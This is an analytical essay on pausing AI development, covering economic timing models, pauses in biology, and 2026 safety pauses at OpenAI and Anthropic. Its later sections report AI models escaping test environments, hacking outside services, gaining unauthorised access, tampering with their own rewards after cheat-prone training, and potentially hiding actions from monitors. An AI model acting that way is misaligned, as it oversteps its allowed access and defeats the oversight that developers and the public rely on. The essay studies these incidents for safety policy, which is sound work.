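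Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 3 if the technology is harmful, and there is a 40% chance that it is. Each period of use loses 0.2 on average, so people should never start if they can't learn whether the technology is harmful. But suppose full use in the first period would reveal whether it is harmful, and people could then stop. They would lose an average of 0.2 in the first period but gain an average of 0.6 in the second, when they would continue only if the technology was harmless, so they should start at once.

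If adoption can't be reversed, a partial trial may be best. At a 30% chance of harm, full use would be worthwhile even if use taught us nothing about the danger, but it is better to start with 58% of the economy and expand only if no harm appears. At 35%, the technology would not be worth using if we learned nothing from it, but a trial in 46% of the economy is worthwhile. (These shares are derived from Gans's assumptions because the formula for partial use in his January 2024 manuscript contains an error.) The chance to learn from irreversible use therefore leads optimists to start with less of the economy, and it can justify a trial for pessimists who would otherwise avoid the technology.

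Gans calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", which never gives anyone a reason to adopt sooner. He thinks laboratory tests work well when the laboratory resembles the world, as in drug trials, but may miss harms that depend on how people react. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but still change people's behaviour once millions use it. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper-style article, therefore recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them.

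This is a good argument about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, the harms he mainly has in mind. It is much weaker for existential risk, because nobody can learn from a launch that kills everyone. In the two-period example, the option value would be zero if launching the machine were the only way to test it. Gans's preferred remedies have the same limit. In a separate working paper, he finds that liability after the fact works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, but no court could award damages after human extinction.

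A limited trial could still be worthwhile if it is much less dangerous than a launch. Suppose a trial of a fatal machine had a 10% chance of ending civilisation and would otherwise reveal the danger. Running the trial first would give a 68% chance of survival, almost as high as with a harmless test. But a limited version may not behave like the full machine, and it might do no damage only because it isn't yet capable of any.

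### Generations that experiment for themselves

Even when people can learn how dangerous a technology is by using it, those who decide may use it too much or too little. In *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, Pitsuwan (2022) models a series of generations that each live for two periods. The young decide whether to use a risky technology, and only they benefit from it, but a catastrophe harms the old as well. Each period of use without a catastrophe makes everyone more confident that the technology is safe.

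A young generation that expects the next one to use the technology anyway may decide to take the benefit first. But it may also hold back, because a safe trial would encourage the next generation to continue, exposing the older generation to the danger without any further benefit. Either way, it does not care what later generations will learn from its experience.

Suppose using the technology gives the young a benefit of 0.2, each living generation loses 1 in a catastrophe, and a dangerous technology has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in each period of use. The table uses Pitsuwan's formulas to show how likely it must be that the technology is dangerous before people stop using it. A discount factor of 0.9 means the next period counts for 90% as much as this one.

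| Damage from a catastrophe | Discount factor | Best limit, counting every generation | Limits the generations might adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period | 0.5 | 27% | 32% to 53% |
| One period | 0.9 | 58% | 28% to 73% |
| One period | 0.99 | 93% | 27% to 79% |
| Permanent | 0.9 | 10% | 17% to 28% |

A range of limits is possible because each generation's best choice depends on what it expects from the next. When the damage is temporary, impatient generations experiment too much. Very patient ones experiment too little, because a planner who cares about the distant future would accept a likely catastrophe now for the chance of finding a technology that everyone later can use. At a discount factor of 0.9, generations might happen to experiment the right amount.

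Permanent damage is closer to an existential catastrophe. Pitsuwan finds that people then no longer race to go first, since those who use the technology when young would also suffer the damage when old. In this example they still experiment too much, because they ignore the harm to everyone born after them. The model doesn't quite describe extinction, though, since its later generations are born into a damaged world rather than never being born.

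Giving the old more say isn't a complete answer. Pitsuwan finds that when the young and old have equal political power and the damage is temporary, society always experiments too little, so nobody learns whether the technology was safe.

### Launching on test results instead of a fixed date

Real tests are rarely as clear as the one in the two-period example. Bostrom's paper on launch timing includes a model with much weaker tests. The model starts when the machine has been built but not launched. The machine's launch risk at that point is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the government thinks each is equally likely, so the average is 50%. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. The engineers test the machine again each time its risk has fallen by a fifth since the last test. The probability that it fails a test equals its launch risk at that time.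 The government updates its beliefs after each result and can launch at any time.

By the time of the first test, safety work alone has lowered the average risk to 40%. If the machine passes, the lower starting risks become more likely, and the average drops to 24%. If it fails, the average rises to 64%. If it passed a second test after safety work had cut the risk by another 20%, the average would fall to 13%, compared with 32% from the same safety work without tests.

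These tests can still be badly wrong. A machine that began with a 99% risk has a 79% risk at the first test, so it passes about one time in five. The tests also don't distinguish well between moderate risks. A machine with a steady 10% risk would pass 90% of the time, and one with a steady 20% risk would pass 80%, so it takes about six passes in a row to double the odds that a machine is the safer one. Bostrom says the tests are better at picking out machines that are "clearly terrible".

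With tests like these, the government should launch early if the machine keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom calculates the best policy of this kind and compares it with the best fixed pause for a government that has the same initial beliefs but runs no tests. Testing makes people better off on average, in some cases by bringing the launch forward and in others by reducing the risk at launch. Most of the expected delays are short, typically no more than a year or two, but they are longer if the machine started out very dangerous.

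The gains look small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to the tests being rare and insensitive. He adds that real tests could also guide the engineers' work. The frequency of the tests depends on the pace of that work. If the launch risk fell by only 5% a year, as in the earlier examples, a test would come about every four and a half years.

The short delays also reflect Bostrom's person-affecting view. A government that wanted to maximise humanity's chance of long-run survival would have reason to wait for more test results. But more tests would not help if a dangerous machine could recognise them and behave well until after the launch, because it would pass as often as a safe one. Testing also helps only if the people in charge act when a machine fails.

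### Does option value always favour waiting?

Waiting to learn more is worthwhile only if useful information is likely enough to arrive. Option value therefore doesn't justify putting off every risky decision, even though people will nearly always know more next year. Suppose nobody knows when researchers will find a way to test the machine that is either safe or fatal. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, waiting one more year before launching is worthwhile only if they have more than about a 0.5% chance of finding the test that year. The threshold rises to 5% if the background risk is 2%.

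Delay can also have irreversible consequences. Another catastrophe may happen during the wait, or, as Bostrom warns, a short pause may become a permanent ban. If waiting for a perfect test carried a 30% chance of a permanent ban, the chance of survival in the two-period example would fall from 70% to 61%. Testing first would still be better than launching at once unless the chance of a permanent ban were more than two-thirds.

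The chance that a pause becomes permanent depends on who pauses. A leading developer can delay its own launch only until a rival catches up. A strictly enforced worldwide agreement lasts longer but is more likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue the work elsewhere. Bostrom also points out that a pause that comes too early and seems pointless may leave people unwilling to pause later. A government that wants to keep its options open should therefore not pause until the machine is advanced enough to test.

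The same reasoning applies to regulation. According to *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early and lose their chance to govern the technology at all if they act too late. The essay recommends that governments now build the capacity to govern AI, however optimistic or pessimistic one is about it. Training inspectors, for example, makes it easier to impose strict rules later without requiring such rules today.

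Waiting to regulate until harm appears makes sense when people can repair the harm. If a machine might be fatal, the government needs some control over its launch before there is proof of danger. A temporary ban on launching can lapse if the machine passes its tests, but the ban keeps the option to launch open only if the government is willing to let it lapse.

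## Would a real pause lower the risk as the models assume?

In the running example, one government owns the only machine of its kind, and the launch risk falls as long as the engineers keep working. AI has many developers in several countries, and most of them are making their systems more capable while they try to make them safer.

Growing capabilities are easy to add to the formula. Let r be the yearly rate at which safety work would lower the launch risk of an unchanging system, and let k be the rate at which new capabilities raise it. Then

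p(t) = p₀e^(−(r − k)t).

In the main example, the launch risk starts at 20%, r is 5% and the background risk is 0.1% a year. If k is 3%, the launch risk falls by only 2% a year, so the best wait lengthens from 46 years to 72 and the chance of long-run survival drops from 93.6% to 88.6%. If k is 5% or more, the launch risk doesn't fall at all, and waiting adds background risk with no benefit. A pause therefore has to hold back capabilities while safety work continues.

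The AI company Anthropic describes a similar case in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It trains its Claude models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. A flawed practice task, or "environment", can teach the model to cheat. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them. If, for illustration, 120 arrived each week and reviewers could check 100, the backlog would reach 400 after 20 weeks and keep growing. Reviewers could clear it in four weeks if no new environments arrived during that time.

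### A month before the system exists and a month after

Safety work may also go faster at some times than at others. In Bostrom's "multiphase" model, the best time to pause is after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. Until AGI is built, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it is built, they can test it under restrictions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall", and it fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

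The table shows one of his scenarios, with a launch risk of 20% when the system is first ready.

| Stage | Yearly fall in launch risk | Fall in one month | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| First 3.6 months afterwards | 70% | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Next five years | 5% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| After that | 2% | 0.2% | still falling |

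Bostrom assumes that a month at the start of the windfall lowers the launch risk about 22 times as much, proportionally, as a month before the system exists. Nobody has measured these rates.

Bostrom then works out the best pause for people alive today, assuming a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after a successful launch, and mild aversion to risk. He finds that if the system is ready now, people should launch at once at a risk of 1%, wait 3.6 months at 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. The best pauses are mostly shorter if the system is still years away, because safety work will already have lowered the risk by the time it arrives.

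The same few pause lengths recur because progress in the model slows at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. The recommended pauses therefore depend heavily on how long Bostrom assumes the windfall lasts. If the first burst of progress lasted a year instead of 3.6 months, the best pause at a 20% risk would be at least a year.

Bostrom also considers speeding up the work before the system exists. In a scenario where AGI is ten years away and launching it today would carry a 20% risk, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The launch then comes 8.7 years earlier than it would with no speed-up or pause.

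Slowing down at the end makes sense on the impersonal view too. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the pause in the table that gives the best chance of long-run survival lasts about 33 years, but the first 1.3 years bring about three quarters of the gain. They raise the chance from 80.0% to 89.4%, and the rest raises it to 92.2%.

The case for hurrying to build the system is much weaker on this view. A year of work before the system exists lowers the launch risk by 5%, and the windfall still comes later. An extra year straight after the windfall does the same, so the launch risk ends up at 9.9% either way. A late pause is better than an early one only while the windfall lasts, and after that the order makes no difference. Bostrom's main reason for hurrying is that people will die of ordinary causes before a later launch.

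### The case for stopping earlier

An advanced system might do harm before anyone releases it. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply when AI gets close to AGI, they will probably rise, for example because of new bioweapons or a major war. He takes this as a reason to keep the late pause short, but it is also a reason to do any long waiting before the system exists.

Suppose an unreleased system adds 2% a year to the hazard rate because it might escape or be stolen. With the numbers in the table, a pause of 1.3 years gives an 87.1% chance of long-run survival. Ten more years of safety work before building the system would raise this to 90.3%, but ten more years afterwards would lower it to 73.1%.

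AI systems have already done harm during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. These were ordinary computer crimes, far from an existential catastrophe, but they show that models can be dangerous before they are launched. OpenAI accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

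Studying the real system may also teach researchers less than the model assumes. After similar incidents with Claude models, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. But the company used the incidents to design new tests, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Bostrom expects this kind of learning from having the real system, though here it came after the damage.

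A late pause may also be too hard to arrange. Bostrom suggests that the length of a late pause will be easier to choose than the date when AGI arrives, because intense competition largely determines the date. But a late pause would come when the rewards of launching are closest, and the same competition would push developers to cut it short. An earlier agreement would give governments time to set up inspections before any developer has a finished system to protect, but the public would be harder to persuade because nobody would know how close the danger was.

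### Ways a pause can fail

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire.

If one country pauses development, the work may move to less cooperative countries or continue in secret. If the rules exempt national security, it may move into military projects, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. How serious this is depends on how easily the work can move. Training the largest systems takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but a few researchers can work on better algorithms almost anywhere. Moving takes time, so the pause may still delay the launch.

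Rivals might catch up during a pause. A developer with a three-month lead could spend it on safety and, at the windfall rate, cut its launch risk from 20% to 14.8%. If it waits any longer, a rival may launch first with the full 20% risk. The developer can reduce this danger by sharing what it learns about safety. Bostrom adds that clear evidence of danger might persuade the rival to stop too.

If a pause stops training while factories keep making chips, developers will have far more computing power when it ends. If the supply doubles every year, a three-year pause leaves them with eight times as much. They could then jump to much more capable systems without learning from the ones in between, which is especially dangerous if the transition risk is convex in speed. Governments could lift the pause in stages, limiting how much larger each new system may be. A pause would be harder to manage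 if it lasted so long that people could build dangerous systems on home computers. To prevent that, governments would also have to restrict chips and research into algorithms, which is much more intrusive.

The pause might come too early. If the public will tolerate only 1.3 years of pausing in total, using all of that time before the system exists lowers a 20% launch risk to 18.7%, while using it during the windfall lowers the risk to 10.5%. But we don't know that an early pause makes people less willing to pause again. It might make a later pause easier, because inspectors and companies would have had practice.

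And it might never end, although an expiry date would make that less likely, as discussed earlier.

Some of the other problems on Bostrom's list could arise without an actual pause. If people call for a pause, nobody listens, and no disaster follows, the public may stop believing their warnings. Badly written rules could also keep safety staff busy with paperwork. These are good reasons to be careful about what to ask for and when, but they apply to many other safety policies too. Bostrom also mentions that failed campaigns might help, since governments and companies may fund more safety research as an alternative to pausing.

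### One company, one country or every country

These problems depend partly on who pauses. The table applies the windfall rates to three pauses with illustrative lengths.

| Who pauses | Length | Launch risk afterwards | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer | 3 months | 14.8% | Its lead is too short |
| One country | 1.3 years | 10.5% | A foreign rival launches first |
| All the main countries | 6.3 years | 8.1% | Some cheat, or the pause never ends |

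Bostrom finds the first fairly attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says that it is unclear who is ahead in AI and that any lead is a matter of months. With a two-month lead, the launch risk would fall no lower than 16.4%.

A national moratorium can last longer and also stops the leader's domestic rivals. In the table, it is better than the three-month pause unless there is more than about a 46% chance that a foreign rival launches first at a 20% risk. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials introduce it for practical reasons. He also considers letting developers proceed once they meet a safety standard. In theory this may be better than an outright ban, but it is hard to write a precise enough standard for a system nobody fully understands.

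An international agreement can include military projects, which a single country would be tempted to exempt. But if both the national and international pauses go as planned, the extra five years raise the chance of survival only from 89.4% to 91.3%. If a permanent ban would leave a 40% chance of survival, as in the testing example, a 4% chance of the ban becoming permanent cancels the gain. The agreement looks better if the national moratorium is likely to fail. With a 30% chance that a foreign rival launches first, the agreement remains the better choice up to about a 9% chance of a permanent ban.

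Bostrom also describes a smaller agreement. If the United States and China were about equally advanced in AI, they could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. This seems the most promising option, because neither side would lose its position during the pause and most of the benefit in his model comes in the first 16 months.

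### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice stopped dangerous research and later resumed it. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours.

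The pause was voluntary and lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, but that the most dangerous experiments should still not be done. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence grew that the work was less dangerous than people had feared.

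The pause produced safety measures, including bacterial strains too weak to survive easily outside a laboratory. Nobody can say how much risk it removed, since the experiments might have been harmless anyway. Conditions were also unusually favourable for a pause, because only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public money, and some of the people who called for the pause were leaders in the field.

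The second pause covered "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but officials later allowed ten to continue.

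The pause lasted just over three years. During that time an advisory board studied the risks and benefits, and in December 2017 the government resumed funding under a new system for reviewing the most dangerous proposals. No one measured how much the risk had fallen. The pause applied only to American federal funding, so laboratories with other sources of money could legally carry on.

Both pauses ended, so a pause need not become permanent. But no international body enforced either one, and Bostrom most fears a permanent ban when such a body enforces the pause.

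### The AI pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. The table lists the main pauses.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments used in its main RL training | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for some large runs |
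| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments, and longer for some |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |

During its April freeze, Anthropic dealt with the backlog of flawed environments. It rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments, which it used again only after fixing them. In a wider security effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

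OpenAI stopped work that summer because of the attack on Hugging Face and because it thought a new model, Astra, might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the attack.

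According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its training systems better, extend its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its large RL run on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it published this account on 1 September.

Rival companies didn't all pause at the same time. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it became the second leading AI company to disclose a pause, Nolan (2026) reports. The pause followed the discovery that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic built an automatic monitor to block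 escape attempts and moved its riskier tests into better-isolated systems. By 31 August, most of the RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found new software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and the company repaired these flaws.

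None of these pauses stopped all AI development at either company, and none was long compared with the delays in the timing models. Even if risk fell at a rate of 70% a year, as Bostrom assumes for the start of the windfall, a two-week pause would lower a 20% launch risk only to 19.1%.

### Did any measured risk fall?

OpenAI has published some encouraging comparisons between Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models very difficult hacking tasks, with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another set of tests, which used people's tricks for getting forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

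These figures compare two different models, so we can't use them to measure the effect of the pause. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the early stages of training. To measure that effect, the company would have had to test the same model before and after the extra work, or train two versions that differed only in that work.

A perfect score also leaves some risk. If a model makes no attempt in 100 independent tests, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%. Astra is also better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rare failure could do more damage. The danger depends on how often a model tries to cause harm and how much harm it can do, and only the first appears to have fallen.

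In a more informative experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training did nothing as severe. This is good evidence that flawed environments can make a model dangerous, and therefore that removing them in the April freeze was useful. It doesn't show how much the freeze reduced the risk, because Anthropic didn't compare its real models with and without the clean-up. The company also admits that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed its automatic warnings, which left flawed environments in use.

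The clearest results concern containment. OpenAI's September tests found escape routes, and closing them should make future escapes harder. But the September incident came less than a month after the company restarted its large training run under new security requirements, so the earlier work had left at least one gap. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they hadn't verified this.

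Better containment mainly lowers the risk of holding a dangerous system before launch. It does less to reduce the launch risk that comes from giving such a system wide access to the world. A company could therefore get much better at preventing escapes during a pause and still have a system almost as dangerous to launch as before.

### Calls for a coordinated pace

Some people at AI companies have asked for more than pauses by individual firms. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, called for greater coordination on the speed of AI development, and Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed it. The company distinguishes between putting safety before speed in its own decisions and stopping a race between companies, which requires governments and the industry to act together. It wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon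 as possible.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

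This was a marked change of emphasis. Amodei's earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, had ended with the words "We have no time to lose", and Haggstrom had criticised him for insisting that pushing ahead was the only option. Outside evaluators would help with one of the problems above, because they could check whether the company had stopped and whether its repairs worked, but they wouldn't by themselves slow anyone down.

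The US government has not ordered a pause. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. The Associated Press reported that in late September President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and signed a voluntary accord with leading technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. The channel could help the two countries negotiate a short joint pause, but they have not agreed to one.
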